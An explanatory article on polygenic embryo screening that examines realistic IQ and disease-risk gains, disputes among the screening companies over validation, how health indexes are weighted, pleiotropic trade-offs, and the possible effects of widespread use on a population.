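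Nucleus's figure is larger because it measures the gap between the best and worst embryos, as Komando explains. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* puts the difference among ten embryos at 14.3 points. Without a score, parents would get an average embryo, not the worst one. The average is halfway between the best and worst, so on Nucleus's own model a couple with ten embryos would gain about 7 points. One outside analysis cited by Komando puts the gain closer to 5.

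In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog, the NAD, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The company said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

### Why the real gain is smaller

The formula assumes that the top-ranked embryo becomes the child. But if the first transfer fails, the clinic moves on to the next embryo in the ranking, and of five embryos, the third is only average and the last two are below average. At the British birth rate of 38% per transfer for patients under 35, only 42% of the families who have a baby will have it from the top-ranked embryo, and the average gain falls from 3.9 IQ points to 1.7. If chromosome testing first raised the birth rate per transfer to 60%, the gain would be 2.6.

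Scores can also be less predictive between siblings, because they share the family background that helps prediction among unrelated people. If one extra point of predicted IQ corresponds to an actual difference of only 0.7 points between siblings, the expected gain from selecting an embryo falls by 30%.

The reduction in risk also depends on ancestry. Herasight estimates that a European couple with five embryos and no family history of type 2 diabetes can reduce their child's risk of the disease by 47%, and an African couple in the same situation by 29%, according to Astral Codex Ten. A marker variant that predicts risk well in one population may predict it poorly in another. Herasight has narrowed the gap, but not closed it, by giving more weight to variants with a known biological function, which are more likely to predict risk across populations.

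The next table applies all three reductions in turn to the 3.9-point example. The figures in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

| Assumption added at each step | Expected gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| The top-ranked of five embryos always becomes the child | 3.9 |
| Each transfer has a 38% chance of a birth | 1.7 |
| The score has 70% of its usual effect between siblings | 1.2 |
| The score explains 4% of the variance in the parents' ancestry group, not 10% | 0.7 |

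An older analysis, *Embryo selection*, modelled the whole IVF process, including lost eggs, failed implantation and miscarriage, for two groups of real patients. It found gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points, though using the much weaker polygenic scores available at the time.

### Picking the lowest risk or excluding the highest

A person either has a disease or does not, so the calculation needs an extra step. Geneticists imagine a hidden scale, called liability, that adds up a person's genetic and environmental risks. Anyone above a threshold on this scale develops the disease. A polygenic score measures part of the liability, so choosing an embryo with a lower score moves the future child further from the threshold.

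Lencz and colleagues used this model to compare two ways of choosing among five embryos. In the first, the clinic excludes any embryo with an extremely high score, such as one in the top 2% of the population, and picks at random from the rest. In the second, it transfers the embryo with the lowest score. For a score that explains up to 10% of the variation in liability, which was about the limit for most diseases in 2021, the first method reduces the risk by less than 10%, and the second reduces it by more than 20% for every disease they modelled. If the score explains 10%, the second method reduces the risk by about half for diseases that affect 5% of people or fewer.

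Excluding only the embryos with the highest risk scores prevents few cases of disease, partly because it rarely changes which embryo is chosen. If the embryos' scores were independent, only about 10% of sets of five (1 − 0.98⁵) would contain one in the top 2%. In addition, most people who develop a common disease have unremarkable scores. Excluding the top quarter or half of scores works better, but it is still less effective than choosing the embryo with the lowest score.

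A small change in a trait can look impressive when it is expressed as a reduction in disease risk. Lencz and colleagues give an example in which selection raises IQ by 2.5 points and an IQ below 70 counts as a disorder. About a third of the people below 70 have an IQ between 67.5 and 70, so a gain of 2.5 points would bring them to 70 or above and reduce the "risk" of the disorder by a third.

Fletcher, Wu and Lu argue in *What's the use?* (2021), a commentary on the paper, that well-informed parents would probably decline the test. Most Americans dislike the idea of enhancing children, so parents might rule out a high-risk embryo but not pick the "best" one. Ruling out high-risk embryos, however, is the method that barely works. Parents who did want the "best" embryo would have to trade one disease off against another. We cannot judge from the companies' early sales whether Fletcher and colleagues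 are right about most parents, since the first buyers of a new technology are seldom typical.

### Relative and absolute risk

Type 1 diabetes affects about 0.34% of Americans. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) cites an estimate that embryo selection could reduce the relative risk by 35% for couples of European ancestry. That would lower the risk from 0.34% to 0.22%, an absolute reduction of 0.12 percentage points. More than 800 couples would have to select embryos to prevent one case.

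Both figures are correct, but a patient who hears only "35%" may think screening makes her child much safer, even though the child already had a 99.66% chance of never developing the disease.

The absolute reduction is larger for parents who start with a higher risk. Lencz and colleagues calculate that, for a disease that affects 5% of people, a child with one affected parent has a 10.0% risk. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos reduces that risk to 5.8%, which means about one fewer case for every 24 such couples. Whether screening is worthwhile therefore depends more on family history than on the advertised percentages.

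### Herasight's tests within families

The most direct way to check an embryo score is to test whether it predicts differences between real siblings. For height, researchers can compare pairs of adult siblings and check whether the one with the higher score is taller. This is harder for diseases because few research databases contain enough pairs in which one sibling is ill and the other healthy.

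Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes a way around the shortage, developed by Alexander Young, a geneticist at the company. The method uses DNA from siblings, or from one parent and a child, to reconstruct the scores of parents whose DNA is missing. Researchers can then compare each person's score with their parents' average. Chance at conception causes this difference, as it does the differences between embryos, so if the difference predicts disease, family background cannot be the reason.

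Herasight built scores for 17 diseases from about 7.3 million variants each, using data from Finland, Britain and the US Million Veteran Program. Sixteen of the scores predicted about as well within families as among unrelated people. The osteoporosis score did not, so the company lowers its predictions for that disease. Scores for type 2 diabetes, prostate cancer, high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease each explained more than 15% of the variation in liability, well above the limit that Lencz and colleagues assumed in 2021 for most diseases.

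For a couple who both have type 2 diabetes, Herasight estimates that choosing from ten embryos would reduce the child's lifetime risk from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, depending on ancestry. Many patients get fewer than ten usable embryos, and the estimate assumes that the chosen one leads to a birth. Even so, this is a substantial benefit for a family with a serious history of the disease, and the within-family results make it much more believable than a prediction tested only on unrelated people. However, Herasight ran those tests itself and has a financial interest in the results because it sells the product.

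### The dispute over validation

Herasight criticized its competitors when it published its results. It objected to a calculator on Genomic Prediction's website that showed the benefit of "selecting from 5 embryos". The calculation was for five unrelated people, which the site disclosed in a note visible only when the reader hovered over the text. Unrelated people vary more than siblings, so this inflates the result by a factor of roughly 1.4 (the square root of two). Herasight calculates that the advertised 38% reduction in type 2 diabetes should have been about 27%. Genomic Prediction's page did acknowledge that reductions in IVF would be "somewhat smaller". Herasight also points to a 2022 Genomic Prediction paper in which 11 of 20 diseases showed no significant reduction in risk between siblings.

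Orchid was criticized for including age when it reported how well it could predict Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's is far more common in old people, so including age makes any test look better, but age can't help distinguish between embryos in a dish, which are all the same age. Orchid defended the choice by saying that it had used the same measure and inputs as the paper it was comparing itself with. Within days of the criticism, it added a figure without age, an area under the curve of 0.724. Herasight replied that the rival score in that paper had reached 0.745 without age, which Orchid did not mention. Orchid offered scores for 12 diseases and had tested six of those scores within families.

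Nucleus received the harshest criticism. Herasight examined five of its reports and found an ADHD score built from 12 variants and a Parkinson's score built from 50. Good scores for such conditions use thousands of variants or more. Many of the other scores appeared to be free public ones that were at least five years old. At the time, Nucleus had published no validation. In October 2025, its founder and several co-authors released a preprint, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), which tests nine disease scores both among strangers and within families. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only a small part of what Nucleus sells.

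Herasight has an interest in discrediting its competitors, but several of its points don't depend on trusting it. Anyone can check the square root of two, and Orchid's revision suggests the criticism was at least partly right. Alexander thought that, apart from the allegations about Nucleus, the complaints showed that some numbers were too high, not that the technology had failed. He was reassured that Young, whom all sides had cited as an authority on misleading scores, had joined Herasight. Young's reputation is a good reason to think the company's work is competent, but he can't judge it independently. Alexander also disclosed a conflict of interest in his survey's note about Herasight.

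### Breast cancer scores in sisters and embryos

Independent evidence is scarcer. One of the most informative studies, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, came from a fertility hospital in Hunan, China, in September 2026. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first tested a breast cancer score on 184 women from families in which one sister had the disease and an older sister did not. The area under the curve was 0.60, with an uncertainty range from 0.52 to 0.68. The low end is close to 0.50, the value expected from guessing.

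The researchers then applied the score to 1,722 embryos from 310 past IVF cycles in which couples had tested for a single-gene disease. These couples tend to have more usable embryos than most IVF patients, yet only 55% of the cycles produced three or more. Embryos from the same cycle typically spanned about 25 percentiles of risk.

The parents' own scores largely determined where that span lay. When both parents had high scores, 71% of their embryos were also in the high-risk group, compared with 7% when at least one parent had a low score. Even the lowest-risk embryo from a high-scoring couple may have a higher score than a random embryo from another couple. In families with a harmful *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* variant, that variant mattered far more than the polygenic score.

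Finally, Wang and colleagues simulated clinics choosing embryos by the score instead of by Gardner grade. The chosen embryo was on average 12 percentiles lower in risk, or 10 if the clinic had first excluded embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes. The researchers stress that this is a change in ranking, not a demonstrated health benefit. With an area under the curve of 0.60, moving from the 50th percentile to the 38th lowers the odds of breast cancer by roughly 10%, so a woman's lifetime risk of 10% would fall to about 9%. About half of the embryos are male, and their risk is already very low.

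### Whether clinics should offer it now

ASRM concludes that clinics should not offer polygenic screening to patients yet, and that researchers should study it only under an ethics board's supervision. It rejects any selection for traits such as height and intelligence as outside the scope of reproductive medicine. European professional societies of geneticists and fertility doctors have also called the practice premature. Capalbo and colleagues, whose review had the support of the European fertility society ESHRE, also want to confine it to research for now.

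Their objections go beyond weak predictions. ASRM warns that patients may reject healthy embryos or go through extra egg collections in search of a better score, and that parents may see a second child as less healthy because its embryo ranked lower. The children will also live in a different environment from the older adults whose data produced the scores. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, is concerned that technology now provides more information about embryos than is clinically useful. Fechtel, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects to the pressure on parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

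Scientists are divided over polygenic embryo screening, Porneso (2026) observes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. Supporters consider a patient who already has five good embryos and must transfer one first. Without a genetic score, she has to choose by visual grade or by chance, neither of which is meant to predict diabetes, so they argue that a weak predictor is better than none. They add that people make other decisions about having children, such as when and with whom, on far worse information and without being asked to wait for a clinical trial.

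Alexander calculates that Genomic Prediction's test costs about $27,000 for each case of type 2 diabetes prevented, assuming a price of $3,250 for five embryos and a risk reduction of 12 percentage points. He thinks most people with diabetes would gladly pay that. With Herasight's correction for siblings, the reduction falls to about 8 points (27% of a 30% risk), and the cost rises to $40,000. Failed transfers would raise it further. Alexander also considers the alternative of investing the money for the child. At 7% a year above inflation, it would grow about 21-fold by the age of 45, turning $40,000 into roughly $840,000. But the same test also covers other diseases, so for a patient who is having IVF anyway, the price is not absurd, whether or not the investment return is counted.

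ASRM answers that a free choice requires accurate information, and that respect for patients' choices cannot by itself justify selling an unproven test. In its statement *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) criticizes papers on the practice as cursory and focused on people's right to all available information. The companies' record supports this objection, since patients who believed the Genomic Prediction calculator or the Nucleus advertisements were relying on information that was wrong rather than merely imperfect.

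The supporters' case is stronger for some patients than for others. Capalbo and colleagues distinguish people who already need IVF, fertile people with a severe disease in the family, and healthy fertile people. For someone who already needs IVF and has several embryos of equal grade, a score tested within families could be a sensible tiebreaker if the absolute risks are clearly stated. It should not override the grade, because a lower chance of pregnancy is a more certain loss than a slightly higher risk of heart disease at 60. A fertile couple with schizophrenia or diabetes in the family may gain more from screening, but the woman would have to take on the burdens of IVF. The case is weak for healthy fertile couples, who would take on the same burdens for a small average gain.

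### Why there are no results from grown children

The first child chosen with a polygenic score is now five or six years old, and most of the diseases on the companies' lists appear in middle age or later. Alexander puts the average age of diagnosis for type 2 diabetes at 45, so the first meaningful results for that disease would arrive in the mid-2060s. ASRM points out that nobody can measure how well the scores predict over a lifetime until those decades have passed. The evidence so far comes from adults who are already old enough to be ill, and the companies assume that a score that works in adult siblings will also work in embryos. This is plausible, since a person's inherited DNA hardly changes after conception, but it assumes that the scores will still hold in a future environment.

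A fair test of embryo screening needs many children and a comparison group, as well as time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in type 2 diabetes from 30% to 22%, researchers would have to follow about 470 selected children and 470 others into old age. For a fall in type 1 diabetes from 0.34% to 0.22%, they would need about 30,000 in each group. Parents who pay for screening are likely to be richer and more health-conscious than average, so their children might be healthier even without selection. Randomly assigning IVF patients to have their embryos ranked or not would solve this problem, but patients who want the ranking may refuse to take part.

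Researchers could check some traits sooner. IQ tests become fairly reliable during primary school, and the first children selected for height will reach their adult height in the 2040s. These checks require someone to keep records, but Smolarczyk, Szeliga and colleagues (2025) report in *Foretelling the Future* that the companies do not verify their selections and that it is unclear whether they will ever follow up the children. By the time researchers have results on heart disease or dementia, the companies will have replaced the scores many times and will no longer sell the versions that were tested.

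## Single-number health indexes for ranking embryos

A couple with five embryos and scores for 20 diseases has 100 predictions to compare, and the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes may have the highest risk of schizophrenia. Genomic Prediction and Herasight therefore combine each embryo's predictions into a single number called a health index. An embryo's rank depends on its genes and on someone's judgment of how many years of life, or of good health, each disease takes away.

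### How an index is built

Genomic Prediction calls its index the Embryo Health Score. *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* describes it as roughly the sum of predicted disease risks, each weighted by how much the disease shortens life. Customers in 2022 received this score along with a percentage risk for each disease, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *DNA embryo screening* (2022).

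Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, give the formula for a version that covers 20 diseases:

index = sum over all diseases of *l* × (*ρ* − *r*)

Here *r* is the embryo's predicted lifetime risk of a disease, *ρ* is the average risk in the population, and *l* is the average number of years of life lost by people with the disease. Suppose type 2 diabetes shortens life by six years on average and affects 30% of people. A 22% risk then adds 6 × (0.30 − 0.22), or 0.48 years, to an embryo's score. Above-average risks subtract years in the same way. The population average is the same for every embryo of the same sex, so it changes their scores but not their order.

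A disease with a weak polygenic score has little influence on the ranking, because its predicted risk is close to average for every embryo. Common diseases have more influence than rare ones. When Widen and colleagues used the index to pick one person from each group of five, the risk of Alzheimer's disease fell by 31% and the risk of major depression fell by 12%. Depression still contributed about four times as much to the gain in life years, mainly because it was about ten times as common in the data.

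Adding up the diseases also treats their effects on lifespan as separate, although many overlap. Obesity shortens life partly by causing diabetes and heart disease. The 20 diseases include both coronary artery disease and heart attack, and an index that includes both gives heart disease more weight than its effect on lifespan justifies. Widen and colleagues left heart attacks out when they measured outcomes, to avoid counting them twice, but kept them in the index used for selection.

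### The test on siblings

Widen and colleagues tested the index on 39,913 people in UK Biobank whose data they had not used to build the scores. They put people into random groups, picked the person with the highest index in each, and compared the medical records of those picked with the records of everyone tested. With groups of five, the people picked had significantly lower rates of 15 of the 20 diseases. Their rates of coronary artery disease, heart attack and type 2 diabetes were more than 40% lower, and no disease was significantly more common among them.

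In groups of ten, the people picked gained about four disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years lost to early death and years spent in poor health. But the people in each group were unrelated, and the equivalent gain for ten sibling embryos would be about 2.8 DALYs (4 / √2), before allowing for failed transfers.

The more relevant test used 21,539 pairs of siblings and 969 sets of three. Picking the sibling with the higher index reduced the rates of many diseases and did not significantly raise any, though its effect on some was uncertain. Capalbo and colleagues put the median reduction among the pairs at about 8% and the largest, for heart attack, at about 22%. In the sets of three, only the reductions in obesity and high cholesterol were statistically significant, because there were so few families.

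An earlier index covering 11 diseases did better. In *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, Treff and colleagues (2020) tested it on 11,883 sibling pairs and found a median risk reduction of 20%. The newer index covers more diseases, so selection has less effect on each one, which may explain part of the difference. Both tests chose between only two siblings. Choosing among five would roughly double the average shift in the index.

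These results are good evidence that selecting on one number can reduce several risks together. However, they come from a company with a product to sell. Genomic Prediction was among the 2022 paper's affiliations, and the company's co-founder, Stephen Hsu, was an author. The UK Biobank volunteers were also at least 40 when they joined, so the data underrepresent diseases that kill young people.

The index also differed systematically between men and women, and the researchers made a sex-adjusted version. A clinic that ranked embryos by the unadjusted index would tend to favour one sex.

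### Herasight's longevity index

Herasight's equivalent is a "polygenic longevity index". Soufi describes it in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* as a tool that combines information about each disease, and NPR (2026) lists longevity among the traits the company screens for. According to Astral Codex Ten, both companies base their indexes on how diseases affect lifespan and on patients' ratings of their quality of life.

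Herasight told Astral Codex Ten that most people would gain one to four years of healthy life. When Alexander tried the index on a set of 20 embryos, the best one gained 1.66 years. If that set was typical, the best of five would gain about one year (1.66 × 1.16 / 1.87), which is at the bottom of the company's range.

### Three embryos and two sets of weights

In the invented example below, the lifespan weights are the years of life lost to each disease, rounded from figures in Orchid's customer guide, *A Reference for Disease Impact*. The healthy-life weights also count years spent ill. To calculate such weights, Widen and colleagues multiply the years between onset and death by a disability factor between 0 and 1, then add the years of life lost. If schizophrenia shortens a patient's life by 15 years and the patient lives with it for 40 years at a disability factor of 0.5, its weight is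 15 + 0.5 × 40, or 35.

| | Embryo A | Embryo B | Embryo C | Lifespan weight | Healthy-life weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of heart disease | 20% | 24% | 23% | 8 | 9 |
| Risk of schizophrenia | 2% | 1% | 1% | 15 | 35 |
| Risk of rheumatoid arthritis | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1 | 11 |
| **Expected years of life lost** | **1.94** | 2.08 | 2.01 | | |
| **Expected healthy years lost** | 2.94 | **2.62** | 2.64 | | |

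With the lifespan weights, embryo A's expected loss is 0.20 × 8 + 0.02 × 15 + 0.04 × 1, or 1.94 years. That is the smallest of the three, so A ranks first. With the healthy-life weights, B ranks first and A last, although the predictions are the same.

Embryo C can also come first. Suppose its predicted IQ is three points higher than the others', and the parents value each point at 0.1 of a healthy year (about five weeks). C's expected loss then falls by 0.3 years, and it ranks first with either set of weights.

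The gaps between the embryos are small. Embryo A scores about seven weeks of life more than embryo B on the lifespan weights, while B scores about four months of healthy life more than A on the other weights. A ranking from first to third doesn't show the size of these gaps, so parents may think the top embryo is much healthier than the next.

### The judgements inside the weights

A weight based only on lifespan gives little or no importance to illnesses that cause pain or disability but rarely kill. Orchid's guide lists "N/A" for the years of life lost to endometriosis, psoriasis, coeliac disease and inflammatory bowel disease, so an index built from that column alone would ignore all four. Counting disability corrects this, but someone must then decide how much worse a year with a condition is than a year without it. People who have the condition may rate it very differently from people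 who imagine having it, and disability critics of prenatal screening would object that part of the loss comes from how society treats people with the condition.

The choice of data can greatly change the weight an index gives a disease. Orchid gives bipolar disorder a loss of 12.9 years, an average over studies from several countries. The European figure was 12.1 years, the American one 21.7 and the African one 29.0. Using the American figure, which came from a single study, would give the disease about 70% more weight for American parents. For type 1 diabetes, Orchid uses a Scottish estimate of 12 years and mentions an American one of 4.

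A simple count of years gives a year lost in old age the same value as one lost in youth. Schizophrenia typically begins at about 25 and Alzheimer's after 75. If parents instead discounted the future at 3.5% a year, as NICE does for IVF, a year lost at 75 would count for 18% of a year lost at 25. Larkin, a mother whose case appears below, might reject that discount, since Alzheimer's was the disease that affected her most emotionally. Treatments may also improve before a late-onset disease begins. Modern treatment has already cut the life lost to rheumatoid arthritis to about one year in one group of patients.

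Weights can also exaggerate the benefit of crossing a diagnostic line, as in the earlier example of an IQ of 70. Orchid's guide assigns a loss of 7.3 years to severe obesity (a BMI of 40 or more). An index would count a drop in BMI from 40.5 to 39.5 as a gain of the full 7.3 years, though the person would have nearly the same health problems.

An index can avoid hand-set weights by predicting lifespan directly. Jukarainen, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic risk factors have a substantial impact on healthy life years*, studied 309,136 people in Finland. Those in the top tenth for a score predicting a shorter life could expect to lose 3.8 more healthy years than everyone else, the largest effect of the 30 scores tested. Heart disease accounted for about a third of that loss. Using such a score still involves a judgement, because it makes a long life the goal and gives most weight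 to whatever shortened the lives of the people studied.

### When one gene affects several traits

Pleiotropy means that one genetic variant affects several traits, so selecting embryos on one score usually changes others. If two scores have a correlation of *c*, an embryo chosen to be one standard deviation lower on the first will be, on average, *c* standard deviations lower on the second. Widen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.22 between the scores for high cholesterol and coronary artery disease. Lowering the cholesterol score by one standard deviation would therefore also lower the heart disease score by about 0.22 standard deviations on average. If the correlation were negative, the second risk would rise.

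The best-known example of a harmful trade-off involves education. According to a calculation published in 2021, choosing an embryo for a high educational-attainment score would raise its risk of bipolar disorder by 16%, from 1.0% to 1.16%, or one extra case for every 625 children. Parents could also select for a low bipolar score, but they would lose some of the expected gain in education, and some of the added risk would remain because the bipolar score is the weaker predictor.

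A newer analysis of 381,688 people in UK Biobank, *Splitting schizophrenia*, published in 2026, supports the link. Each standard deviation increase in the bipolar score was associated with 0.14 more years of education, or about seven weeks. The association could partly reflect family background, because the analysis compared people from different families.

The same analysis found no link between education and the schizophrenia score. This contradicts the example in Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*, which warns that parents who select against schizophrenia might inadvertently choose an embryo with a lower education score. Trade-offs reported in one dataset may not appear in another.

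Widen and colleagues found that most pairs of disease risk scores had little or no correlation. Most of the rest were positively correlated, so a lower risk of one disease tended to go with a lower risk of the other. A few pairs, such as type 1 diabetes and inflammatory bowel disease, were negatively correlated. The researchers also checked 11 diseases outside the index and found no sign that a higher index made any of them more likely. Soufi reports Herasight's claim that harmful trade-offs are rare, and that choosing an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia also tends to lower the risks of severe depression and bipolar disorder. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a forum summary of a Herasight study, says that genes linked to higher intelligence generally go with fewer psychiatric diagnoses.

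Alexander defends selection with a thought experiment. A parent whose daughter got into Harvard would not be upset to learn that high intelligence slightly raises the risk of anorexia, so it seems odd to object to the same combination when it comes from choosing an embryo. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single trade-off rules out selection, but it works less well for unknown side effects, which parents cannot weigh. Turkheimer, in *The New Eugenics Companies*, calls pleiotropy "a huge problem" because scientists generally don't know what the genes behind a behavioural score do. Jukarainen and colleagues found that the typical score in their study was associated with 16 diseases, so side effects, good or bad, are normal.

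The two sets of findings are compatible because the reassuring correlations are mainly between diseases, while the bipolar example concerns selection for a social outcome. To judge a trade-off, parents would need to know whether the correlation also holds between siblings, how common the second condition is in their family, and how much they care about each outcome. Using Orchid's figure of 12.9 years of life lost to bipolar disorder, an extra 0.16 percentage points of risk shortens life by an average of about a week per child, though the whole loss falls on the few who become ill. If a family history raised the starting risk to 10%, the same relative increase would add 1.6 points, for an average reduction of about ten weeks. When both scores are available, parents should compare them for each embryo, since the embryo with the best education score may also have a low bipolar score.

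### Who sets the weights

Genomic Prediction's researchers took their weights from published estimates of life expectancy. The 2022 paper gives the formula, but it does not show which weights the company uses in its current reports. Orchid's guide, updated in May 2026, instead gives couples a table of onset ages and years of life lost, explains where each figure came from, and leaves couples to compare the diseases.

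Herasight's customers can ignore its index and use the individual predictions, as Anfei Larkin describes doing in *My Family's Embryo Selection Process*. She and her husband made a spreadsheet with a row for each of their eight embryos with normal chromosomes and a column for each of about 20 traits. They separately assigned a weight to every trait, asking, for example, how much extra risk of ADHD would cancel out five more IQ points. They then discussed the largest differences between their weights, put the weights on a common scale and averaged them.

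Larkin and her husband disagreed most about intelligence, which accounted for 13% of the possible variation in the embryos' scores under her weights and 5% under his. The winning embryo, which became their son, had the third-highest predicted IQ, a middling risk of schizophrenia and the lowest risk of diabetes.

Even these parents could not include every trait they cared about in their ranking. They cared a lot about depression, but Herasight didn't offer a prediction for it because the score was too weak. A reader's comment on GeneSmith's *The practical guide to superbabies* says that a cheaper Herasight product leaves out IQ. Whether intelligence counts in the ranking can therefore depend on how much a customer pays.

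Customers also have to trust the predictions that go into the spreadsheet. Herasight has withheld details of the algorithm behind its IQ score, so outsiders cannot verify how much of the variation in IQ the score explains. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) argue that little compels the companies to be transparent about their science.

### How the display may affect the choice

GeneSmith, who has worked at two embryo-testing companies and talked to dozens of parents, reports that few are as thorough as Larkin. Most rule out embryos with an exceptionally high risk of a serious disease, then choose the one that scores best on one or two things, usually IQ or a disease in the family. These early customers are unlikely to be typical, but their behaviour suggests that parents do not always choose by an overall index. Capalbo and colleagues also expect some parents to focus on a few severe diseases,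 since other diseases on the list are mild or preventable.

Another commenter on the guide suggests discarding any embryo that is worse than another on every trait the parents care about, because no set of weights could rank it first. This is sound, but it rarely eliminates an embryo when the list of traits is long. If the traits were independent, the chance that one embryo was worse than a particular other on all of them would be one in eight for three traits and about one in a million for 20. Parents who want to avoid weights would first have to choose which traits to ignore, which means giving those traits a weight of zero.

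No published trial seems to have tested how an embryo ranking or a default display affects parents' decisions. The closest evidence comes from other areas of medicine. Patients are more willing to accept a treatment, and doctors to prescribe it, when they see the relative rather than the absolute reduction in risk. A list sorted by health index could similarly influence parents, especially if they are tired and have to choose quickly. Astral Codex Ten predicts that some parents will follow the companies' indexes "slavishly" and others will second-guess them.

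A company could test whether the display order influences parents' choices by randomly assigning customers to see their embryos either in index order or in the order the laboratory numbered them, with the same predictions in both reports. If more parents in the first group chose the embryo with the highest index, the order would be influencing them. The company could also let customers change the index's weights to see how easily the top-ranked embryo changes.

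## What wide use of embryo selection would do to a population

If every child in a country came from the top-scoring of five embryos, and the polygenic score worked as well as in the earlier IQ example, the average IQ of that generation would rise by 3.9 points. At the present level of use, the rise is far too small for any test to detect. The size of any future rise depends mostly on how many parents use embryo selection and whether they select for the same trait.

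### From one family to a country

The "share times shift" formula calculates the national change by multiplying the share of births that involve selection by the average gain per selected child. The smallest share in the table, 0.26%, assumes that a tenth of US IVF births in 2023 involved ranking embryos by predicted IQ. The 9% share is close to what Denmark would reach if every IVF birth there involved selection. The three gains come from the earlier calculation: 3.9 points if the top embryo always becomes the child, 1.7 after accounting for failed transfers, and 0.7 if the score also predicts less accurately between siblings and in the parents' ancestry group.

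| Share of births selected | Gain of 3.9 points each | Gain of 1.7 | Gain of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 9% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

All three columns assume that each couple has five usable embryos, that parents rank them by predicted IQ and nothing else, and that homes and schools stay the same. The first two also assume a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ. The Infinitesimal cites a sibling study that puts the ceiling for such scores within families at 14%, and gives 4.9% for an existing score. Those figures would change the 3.9 points to 4.6 and 2.7. (Herasight's 16% is for unrelated people, so it isn't directly comparable.)

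The table describes one generation of babies, but a whole population changes much more slowly. If people live to about 80, ten years of selection in 9% of births would raise the average IQ of everyone alive by about 0.04 points.

A small change in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. About 2.3% of people have an IQ above 130. With universal selection and the full 3.9-point gain, that share would rise to about 4%, and the share below 70 would fall by about half. With selection in only 9% of births, the share above 130 would rise to just 2.4%.

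People would remain almost as varied as before. Choosing the best of five embryos removes part of the variation between siblings that the score captures, but this is a small part of all variation, so the standard deviation of IQ would fall from 15 points to about 14.8. This supports the philosopher Jessica Flanigan's argument in Human Progress' *The potential of embryonic screening* that human genetic diversity would not meaningfully shrink even if everyone chose the tallest embryo.

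### Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) drew up the best-known scenarios for how such selection might spread, with use at about 0.25%, 10%, and more than 90% of births. At the lowest level, they expected selection among ordinary IVF embryos to have a negligible effect on society within a generation. At 10%, with ten embryos to choose from, selected children could make up a large fraction of the students at the most selective universities. Above 90%, very high scores would become several times as common by the second generation.

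The paper's simulated gains per child were larger than today's scores allow. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes a simulation of ten million couples in which choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points. The simulation assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points between siblings and a test that measured all of that variation. The gain formula gives the same result for a score that explains 50% of the variance in the population. For a score that explains 10%, it gives a gain of 5.2 points.

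| Share of births selected (best of ten embryos) | Shulman and Bostrom's gain | Gain with a 10% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10.4 | 4.6 |

The blog post predicted that researchers would find the relevant genes within five to ten years. Ten years later, the strongest score on sale explains about 16% of the variance. Shulman and Bostrom, who were more cautious about the timing, concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have a significant but not drastic effect over 50 years, with larger effects possible over several generations.

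In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), the source of the earlier estimates of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points, Branwen doubts that use of embryo selection could ever exceed about 10% of the American population, because IVF is too burdensome for people who don't need it. He expects the gain per child to start at around 0.1 standard deviations and never exceed 0.5, which for IQ is 1.5 to 7.5 points. At 10% use, the national average would rise by 0.15 to 0.75 points.

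### How many parents would use it

Far more people say they are interested in embryo screening than have paid for it. Genetic Literacy Project's *The future creeps closer* (2024) describes Harvard research in which about two thirds of Americans liked the idea, and nearly a third said they would consider IVF solely for screening. In a Harvard Medical School survey reported by the Center for Genetics and Society, three in four American adults supported screening for disease risks, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease.

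People who express interest in a survey may not go through with IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding. If a third of American births came from IVF, clinics would have to produce about 1.2 million IVF babies a year, 12 times as many as in 2024.

Opinion could still change quickly. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. It also repeats Shulman and Bostrom's observation that approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born, then rose dramatically. But people who approve of a treatment don't necessarily use it. IVF has had broad support for decades and still accounts for only about 3% of American births, mainly because most couples can conceive without it.

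### Natural selection on education scores

Some polygenic scores already change between generations because people with different scores have different numbers of children. Researchers usually measure these changes in standard deviations of the score, not of the trait. On that scale, the best of five embryos is 0.82 standard deviations above average (1.16 / √2). Selection in 9% of births would raise the average score by 0.074 standard deviations, and selection in 0.26% would raise it by 0.002.

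In 2017, researchers at the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics reported that the average genetic score for education among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. To offset the fall over a 30-year generation, about 0.03 standard deviations, just under 4% of parents would have to choose the highest-scoring of five embryos. That is more than the share of American births that follow IVF, but less than half the share in Denmark.

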